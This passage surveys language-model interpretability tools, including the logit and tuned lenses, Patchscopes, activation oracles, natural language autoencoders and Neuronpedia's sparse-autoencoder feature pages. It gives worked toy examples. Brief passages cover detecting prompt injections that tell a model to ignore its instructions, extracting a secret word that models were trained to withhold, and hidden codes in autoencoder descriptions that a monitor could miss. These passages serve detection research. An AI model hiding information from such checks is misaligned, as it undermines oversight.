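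The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google researchers released in 2020, runs in a browser and shows a table of examples, the model's predictions, salience maps, attention maps and a plot of embeddings on one page. A salience map colours each word by its estimated importance, for instance by the size of its gradient. The user can edit an example, run the model again and compare the two versions side by side.

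Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, demonstrated this with a BERT model that classifies film reviews. It was right on all 56 reviews that contained "not" in SST's development set (examples set aside for checking a model while it is being built), but that alone doesn't show that it handles negation. For one review, the salience map picked out "not" and "ultimate", so they changed each in turn:

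| Review | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Mildly positive |

The first edit shows that "not" affects the prediction. The second rules out the simplest explanation, that the model treats "not" as a negative word wherever it occurs, because "not" and "worst" together gave a positive result. Attention weights could not have settled either point. An edit runs the model again, so the new output reflects every head, value vector and MLP block. But it doesn't show where in the model the effect arises, which is what activation patching is for. Deleting a word also shifts every later token by one position, so a replacement of the same length is a cleaner test.

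LIT can also test for a suspected gender bias across a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to, using sentences about jobs in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% of the time for female ones. Vig's doctor and nurse example raised the same concern about a different model, but it used an attention map, which can't provide an error rate.

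The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) became the Learning Interpretability Tool with version 0.5, when it could also handle images and tables and its limit rose from about 10,000 examples to 100,000. According to LIT's release notes, version 1.1 added salience maps for generated text, and the newest version is 1.3.1. The project's GitHub page says a small team is actively developing LIT, although the main changes in versions 1.2 and 1.3 were to packaging and deployment.

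TransformerLens includes a wrapper for LIT, documented in *transformer_lens.lit package*, which gives LIT a model's next-token predictions, attention patterns, embeddings and gradients for texts of up to 512 tokens by default. The wrapper accepts only a HookedTransformer and raises an error for any other model. The maintainers plan to remove that class in the next major version, so the wrapper will need to be rewritten to keep working.

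The package also includes a generator for Mary and John sentences. Its template always makes the first name the giver, so the right answer is always the second name, and a model that just repeated the second name would get every sentence right. Users can test for more than that by adding sentences in which the second name is the giver.

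## InTraVisTo and the display of hidden states as words

An attention map shows where a head may take information from, but not what the information is. To find out, researchers often convert hidden states into words from the model's vocabulary. InTraVisTo, a browser tool from 2025, does this for every layer and token and shows the words in a grid. The method behind it, the logit lens, dates from 2020. Newer methods produce whole sentences.

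### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied them to the hidden states after earlier layers as well:

```
p_l = softmax( norm(h_l) · W_U )
```

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

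Take a tiny model with two numbers per hidden state, a three-word vocabulary and a normalisation that divides by the root mean square. If the state after a middle layer is (1, 7), the mean of the squares is 25, and dividing by 5 gives (0.2, 1.4). Each logit is the dot product of this vector with the word's column in W_U:

| Word | Column of W_U | Logit | exp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
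| John | (0, 2) | 2.8 | 16.44 | 0.82 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.11 |

A viewer would put "John" in the cell for this layer and token.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and often a good guess well before the last layer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at first and "oregressive" later.

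The method works only if the layers use roughly the same directions to represent the same things. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why they might. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate the stream at every layer and still compute the same output, in which case the lens would produce nonsense.

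### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails on several models. For one prompt on GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

They identified two causes. First, the logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add. If those layers always add something similar, the output layer receives a vector unlike any it gets in normal use. Second, the directions drift from layer to layer, and some layers have a few coordinates with extreme values that others lack.

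If the later layers of the toy model swap the two coordinates, the state (1, 7) becomes (7, 1), and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.82. The logit lens gave "John" the same probability at the middle layer, although the model was already going to predict "Mary".

The tuned lens corrects for this with one affine map per layer, a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

```
TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l·h + b_l)
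```

In the toy model, the right A_l makes the same swap as the later layers, turning (1, 7) into (7, 1), and b_l is zero. For real models, Belrose and colleagues started from a map that changes nothing and trained it to bring the lens's distribution close to the model's final one. Training used about 66 million tokens and took less than an hour for all layers on eight A40 GPUs. For GPT-2 small, each layer's map has about 590,000 parameters, whereas a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million.

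In 2023, the tuned lens was a clear improvement on the logit lens. It predicted the next token better on models with up to 20 billion parameters and was much less biased towards particular words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

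Belrose and colleagues also used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompt injections, which are texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. On one set of yes/no questions, the detector scored 0.61 with the logit lens and 1.00 with the tuned lens, where 0.5 is chance. However, a detector that used the middle layer's hidden states directly did better on two of the nine tasks and worse on one, so converting the states into predictions had little advantage here.

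### InTraVisTo's heatmap

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, chose not to use trained maps, because the tool would then work only on models for which someone had trained them. Their default decoder mixes two matrices that every model already has. One is the output matrix of the logit lens. The other is the input embedding matrix, turned on its side so that it converts vectors into tokens. In GPT-2 the two are the same, but in Mistral and Llama they differ, and Brunello and colleagues found the input matrix more readable in early layers and the output matrix in late ones. For layer l of L, the mixture is

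```
W_l = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out
```

At layer 8 of 32, the decoder is three parts input matrix and one part output matrix. A model's representation may not change linearly across layers, and Brunello and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with either lens. Because the mixture varies by layer, so does the meaning of a word in the grid. A "3" near the bottom means that the state resembles the embedding of an input "3", while near the top it means that the model is about to output "3".

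Each column of the heatmap is a token position and each row a layer. The colour gives the probability of the displayed word, or the entropy of the distribution if the user prefers. Users can also decode only what the attention or MLP block adds at a layer, and colour the cells by that block's share:

```
share = ‖update‖ / (‖update‖ + ‖state before the update‖)
```

An update of length 2 added to a state of length 8 has a share of 20%.

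### Flow diagrams and edited states

The second display is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows the size of a flow. InTraVisTo calculates the flows backwards from the prediction. Suppose 100 units arrive at a state and the MLP block's share is 20%. Then 20 units pass through the MLP, but all 100 reach the state just below, because that state is also the MLP's input. If the attention block's share there is 10%, 90 units continue down the same column. The other 10 go to the positions that attention drew on, in proportion to their attention weights averaged over all heads.

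These flows measure the size of an update rather than its effect, and a large update may hardly change the logits. Averaging the attention weights also ignores the length of the value vectors, so attention sinks would still receive a large flow. InTraVisTo can instead weight the flows by how similar the decoded distributions are, but similarity doesn't show causation either.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrated the tool on Mistral-7B, which they asked to reverse the number 13843234. The model answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the last 3. In the heatmap, the wrong 3 became likely about one layer later than the correct digits, and its probability stayed lower. The MLP output four layers from the top decoded to "8", so they concluded that the model had probably computed the right digit and then lost it. In the Sankey diagram, that MLP block accounted for 1.7% of the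 flow and the others in its layer for at least 1.8%, a difference too small to be much evidence for that conclusion.

To test their idea, they edited a hidden state. InTraVisTo replaces the part of a state h that points towards one token's embedding with another's, both scaled to length 1:

```
h_new = h + (h·e_old) · (e_new − e_old)
```

If h is (3, 1), e_old is (1, 0) and e_new is (0, 1), the result is (0, 4). Replacing "3" with "8" before the error gave 432348313, which has the eight digits in the right order and an extra 3 at the end. (The caption of the matching heatmap gives the answer without the extra digit, but the heatmap itself includes it.)

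As expected, the edit shows that the state at that position affects the next digit, but it doesn't show that the MLP block had found the right answer. Amplifying that block's output with a library such as nnsight would test this more directly. Brunello and colleagues give worked examples like this one but no benchmark or user study, so InTraVisTo's main proven use is to suggest experiments.

InTraVisTo is a research viewer that lets users enter any prompt, run the model and change its states without programming. *AnimatedLLM*, by Kasner and Dušek (2026), is a simpler tool for teaching. It plays recorded runs of five models on selected prompts, in four animated views of text generation and training. It runs in a browser without a live model, which suits a classroom, but new prompts and interventions require new recordings. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high-school students and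 report generally positive feedback, but didn't measure learning. Transformer Explainer and LLM Visualization give more mathematical detail, for a more technical audience.

### What a decoded word leaves out

The unembedding matrix is only one of many matrices that act on the residual stream, and later layers may depend on directions that hardly affect the logits. In the Mary and John task, for instance, a logit lens at the second mention of the giver's name shows guesses about the next word but not the information that heads in layers 7 and 8 will move to the final token.

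nostalgebraist found a similar gap with a text that twice contains the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top guess only in the last few layers. Some trace of it must have been available earlier in a form that the lens didn't decode. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the method shows "some of what is going on", not all of it.

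A trained decoder can have the opposite problem and show too much. If a state contains clues that the model will later use to work out an answer, an affine map could learn to go straight from the clues to the answer. Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by training the tuned lens on the model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens. They also removed the directions that mattered most to the lens from a layer of Pythia 410M and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The tuned lens therefore relies on directions that the model also uses, though the model may not yet have reached the prediction that the lens displays.

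### Patchscopes

Language models can write text, so a model can also put its own hidden states into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, did this with a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save one hidden state.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for a description and has a placeholder, such as "x", for the thing to describe.
3. Run the second prompt and replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one at a chosen layer.
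4. Let the model continue the text.

For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the description generated from the hidden state at the last token, "Wales", changed over the first six layers of Vicuna 13B. The first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, layer 5 a description of the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and layer 6 a description of Diana herself. This suggests that the first six layers gradually combine the words into one name, a process that the logit lens mostly does not show.

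The description from layer 6 also included Diana's dates and charity work. These facts may not have been in the saved state, since the later layers could have added them once the state identified her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged that the text a model produces from a state may contain more information than the state itself.

Patchscopes used another prompt, which repeats random words in the form "word → word", to recover the model's next-token prediction. In four models, this method was more accurate than both the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 onwards. Patchscopes also significantly outperformed a trained probe on six of 12 tasks about facts and common sense. On the company CEO task, it was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes because it tried inserting the state at every layer, and an answer counted as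 correct if it appeared anywhere in any of the resulting texts. The probe had one guess, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train and test it on.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such tasks need activations. Given only the original text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the same questions correctly, compared with 38% using Patchscopes and 64% using a decoder trained to answer questions about activations. In tests where the decoder had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge, so a fluent and correct answer may reveal nothing about the activation beyond the input text.

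### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, each starting from a copy of the model it would examine. The question includes one placeholder per activation, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation v to the placeholder's state h, scaled to the same length:

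```
h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖
```

The training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about a system prompt, yes/no classifications, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

In one test, researchers had trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%.

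Another test partly answers the objection by Li and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle came from the original model, which hadn't been trained on these facts. On open models, it answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. Oracles can therefore extract information that is in neither the text nor their own weights, but most of their answers on this test were wrong. The answers also don't indicate uncertainty, so users can't tell from the tone which ones are right.

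### Natural language autoencoders

With an oracle, a researcher has to know what to ask, and the question itself may suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

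```
FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h_mean‖²
```

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Initial training of both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded better reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, this second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. Neuronpedia (2026) lets users try NLAs for several open models.

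Researchers can change the model's behaviour by editing these descriptions and turning them back into activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of a couplet's first line, the NLA's description of its state mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words, turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then changed its rhyme to match the edit about half the time.

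NLAs also helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

But NLAs invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. They advise users to read for themes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is the problem, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

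An experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) supports this. Dingeto took descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and changed 1,517 specific claims to false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction detectably worse, even though the original descriptions reconstructed the activations well. The true figure is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but the reconstruction score clearly depends much more on the gist than on individual facts.

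Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial models. These were false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. However, a false claim keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so their test could miss a code of this kind.

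It is unclear whether more training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, slowed this increase by training on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one.

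Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen3-8B by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at finding concepts they had inserted in an early layer.

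Qwen3-8B guessed the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay writer, either from the text itself or from the NLA's descriptions. It was usually more accurate with the descriptions, so they contained information that the model had but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model may be the simpler tool for questions about the text.

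After the first 100 of 500 training steps, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers, although the reconstruction kept improving. Neither more training nor any of the changes to the method helped the NLA show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Running the prompt again without the hint shows directly whether the hint caused the error, and they used this method to determine the correct answers for this test.

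## Neuronpedia and the browsing of features

Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets users search about 50 million directions in activation space. Each direction has a page, called a feature dashboard, with the texts that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely and a short label. A dashboard shows more of the evidence than a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in fluent sentences that are hard to check.

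### The trouble with neurons

Every transformer has MLP neurons, so they would be the obvious thing to browse. Researchers tried this early on, first in image models. Some neurons responded to one recognisable thing, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to several unrelated things. The most famous example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

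The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts occur at a time, a model can give each one its own direction with only slight interference. It can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in representing many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add the practical difficulty that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to say when one is active.

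### A dictionary small enough to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation h as a list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

```
z  = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)
h' = W_dec·z + b_dec
```

The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, which for GPT-2 small means 24,576 features. The function f removes negative values. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces them with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

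```
loss = ‖h − h'‖² + λ·(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)
```

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the balance.

Take an activation with two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a dictionary of three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let W_enc have the same three vectors as its rows, with b_enc = (−4, −4, −0.5) and b_dec = 0. The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 4 = 0 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so after ReLU only the third feature is active. The table compares this result with other possible values of z, for λ = 1:

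| z | h' | Squared error | Sum of z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two rows both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. The penalty also makes the best activation slightly weaker than the accurate one, so the best solution reconstructs (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). At λ = 10, the best solution switches every feature off. Top-k SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to zero.

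Neuronpedia has no pages for what an SAE fails to reconstruct, and in real SAEs this reconstruction error is serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a model's residual stream at one layer is replaced with the SAE's version, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but pointed out that converting a loss into compute is difficult. The estimate applies to the SAEs of 2024.

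### One page, part by part

Feature 141,630 in a dictionary for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B has the label "the concept of drift". The texts on its page come from 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, according to Neuronpedia, or about 122 million tokens. Most of such a page takes only a few lines of code. In simplified form, with one row of H per token and i for the feature's number:

```python
z = torch.relu(H @ W_enc.T + b_enc)        # one column per feature

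top_tokens = z[:, i].topk(20).indices      # centres of the top-activating texts
density    = (z[:, i] > 0).float().mean()  # share of tokens on which the feature is active
histogram  = torch.histc(z[:, i][z[:, i] > 0], bins=50)
effects    = W_dec[:, i] @ W_U             # highest: promoted tokens; lowest: suppressed tokens
steered    = h + strength * W_dec[:, i]    # the steering control
```

Users usually pay the most attention to the texts that activate a feature most strongly. These texts show only the extreme end of the histogram, and the feature may respond to something else at lower activations. Dashboards therefore often include samples from several ranges of activation, as Hanna and colleagues describe.

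A feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, indicates roughly how selective it is. On another Neuronpedia page, for a feature labelled "terms related to audio calibration and measurement variations", the density is 0.044%. That page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so the feature was active on roughly 1,400 of 3.1 million tokens.

The promoted and suppressed tokens come from applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. They can be informative, but most of those on the calibration page aren't. The top ten include " drift" and " systematic", but also fragments such as "ikh" and "ffen", with values at least as high. Like direct logit attribution, the list leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

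Steering adds the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. In the small example, steering with the third feature at strength 2 changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). On Neuronpedia, users can set the strength and compare the steered text with the model's normal output. If the model starts writing about drift, the direction influences the output in the way the label suggests. The test doesn't show that the feature is active whenever a text mentions drift.

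SAELens, a Python library, trains SAEs and loads published ones. According to *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Anthropic designed the first feature dashboards, Callum McDougall reproduced them in SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia adopted SAE Vis. The same post explains that a feature's top examples can be misleading, so Neuronpedia runs live models to let users try the feature on their own text.

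Neuronpedia covers more than 30 models with public weights, from GPT-2 small and Pythia 70M to Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b, Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On November 9, 2026, the site added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, as listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. It also added ICA Lens, which uses a standard statistical method to look for readable directions and so needs no trained dictionary, as *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* explains.

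Some releases lack functions that others have. For instance, users can't run new text through Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE*, so they can only look at the stored examples. Hosted tools can also be discontinued. Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo and API for Llama 3.3 70B in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, though Neuronpedia still lists the SAE.

### Labels written by language models

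Language models write the labels because there are millions of pages, too many for people to read. According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the method behind the "drift" label gives the labelling model 24 tokens of text around each activation peak, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

The quality of a feature's label depends heavily on the information given to the labelling model. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that an older method labelled "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model. In every top example, the token after the peak activation was "8". The older method mainly used the tokens where the feature was active. Lin's new method also included the tokens that came next, and it produced the label "say 8". For another feature, the old label mixed locations,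 political words and code, but the promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label was "cities". Lin acknowledges that the new method may miss patterns that extend over longer texts, though he had not found a case.

Researchers score a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and some texts and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, which takes more compute, the model predicts the activation at each token. Many labels on Neuronpedia have no score. For example, the page for a Gemma 3 27B feature labelled "for and let loops with j" shows "No Scores" next to a button for generating a new label.

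A high score on the top examples can also overstate how interpretable a feature is. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated its scoring on randomly chosen text fragments. The scores fell significantly, although SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers.

### The same direction, other texts

The best-known warning about top examples predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaning in what they called neurons, the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at the marker token that opens every input. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset: those from Quora all asked about the meaning of a song, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described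 people taking out or handing over objects.

To find out how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from one dataset, without knowing whether a set consisted of top examples or random sentences:

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
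| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real, but they changed with the dataset. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Random directions gave patterns just as often, so finding one is not evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion largely to two properties of BERT's hidden states. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one dataset to the next.

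This may apply less to SAE pages, because training picks out an SAE's directions for helping to reconstruct activations, which makes them less arbitrary than coordinates of the residual stream. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own work on neurons that predict a particular next token may avoid the illusion, partly because the examples came from the Pile, a mixture of many text sources. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those sources, but the paper concedes that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in one kind of text. The top examples for "the concept of drift" all come from chat datasets, so they don't show what the feature responds to in source code or novels. Neuronpedia says its dashboards for gpt-oss-20b include examples from both chat and other text, which partly addresses this problem.

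An unsuitable dataset can also make a page unreadable. In 2026, Neuronpedia published pages for a model that OpenAI had trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which makes its circuits easier to follow. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the top examples in the first attempts made no sense, because ordinary samples of Python contain comments, strings and variable names with words the model had never encountered in training. They also report that the usual labelling methods gave descriptions like "snippets of code", which are true of everything in the dataset.

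Lin and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar words in the samples and wrote a labelling method for Python, which gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". The pages also needed a second list of examples because negative activations carry meaning in this model. One neuron is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function `sorted`, and a standard page would have shown only the examples with `for`. However, they warn that nobody has fully validated these pages for research.

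### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs found the concepts a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They then paired every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

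SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features across training runs. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a user who searches a dictionary for a concept and finds nothing can't conclude that the model lacks it.

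Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs with the penalty on z overlapped more than Top-k SAEs did, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, but reject the idea that it is a complete inventory.

### Readable features in untrained models

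In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether readable features are evidence that a model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

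In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained and random weights often had similar reconstruction scores too. A random transformer can't have learned any concepts, but it still produces similar activations each time it receives the same token, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to label correctly.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in random ones. They accept that some SAE features clearly reflect learned computation, but criticise the use of the average label score as evidence for it. The overlap was also weaker in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that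 label scores did separate trained from random ones. A researcher can repeat the comparison with a randomised copy of the model, which requires training one more SAE and labelling its features.

### A test with known features

All these studies are limited because nobody has a list of the features that a language model actually uses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from its own list of 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, and an activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The benchmark is part of SAELens, and training one SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes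 on an H100.

The comparison covered five types of SAE, each trained with 4,096 features. Each SAE feature was matched to the true feature with the most similar direction, then scored on how well it detected that feature. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general features in the smallest part. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels for each feature, reached 0.974. The labels give it an advantage, but its score shows that most of the information was available to a simple linear method.

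Reconstruction turned out to be a poor guide to quality. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick one feature at a time and subtract it before choosing the next, reconstructed them best but did poorly at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs learned to use the overlap to improve their reconstructions, while their features got worse.

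Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave the SAEs fewer features (4,096) than the benchmark contains (16,384), because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary. They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its features are straight directions by construction, as SAEs assume, but the features of real models may not be. The SAEs made mistakes even though this assumption held, so the common explanation that SAEs fail because real models break it can't be the whole explanation.

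### Neurons reconsidered

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether a dictionary is needed at all. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main role. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but in a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, in the range where neurons fire strongly.

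Part of the older problem may have been that labels described only what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, and the automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by what it adds, the neuron has a single function, much like the "say 8" feature. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

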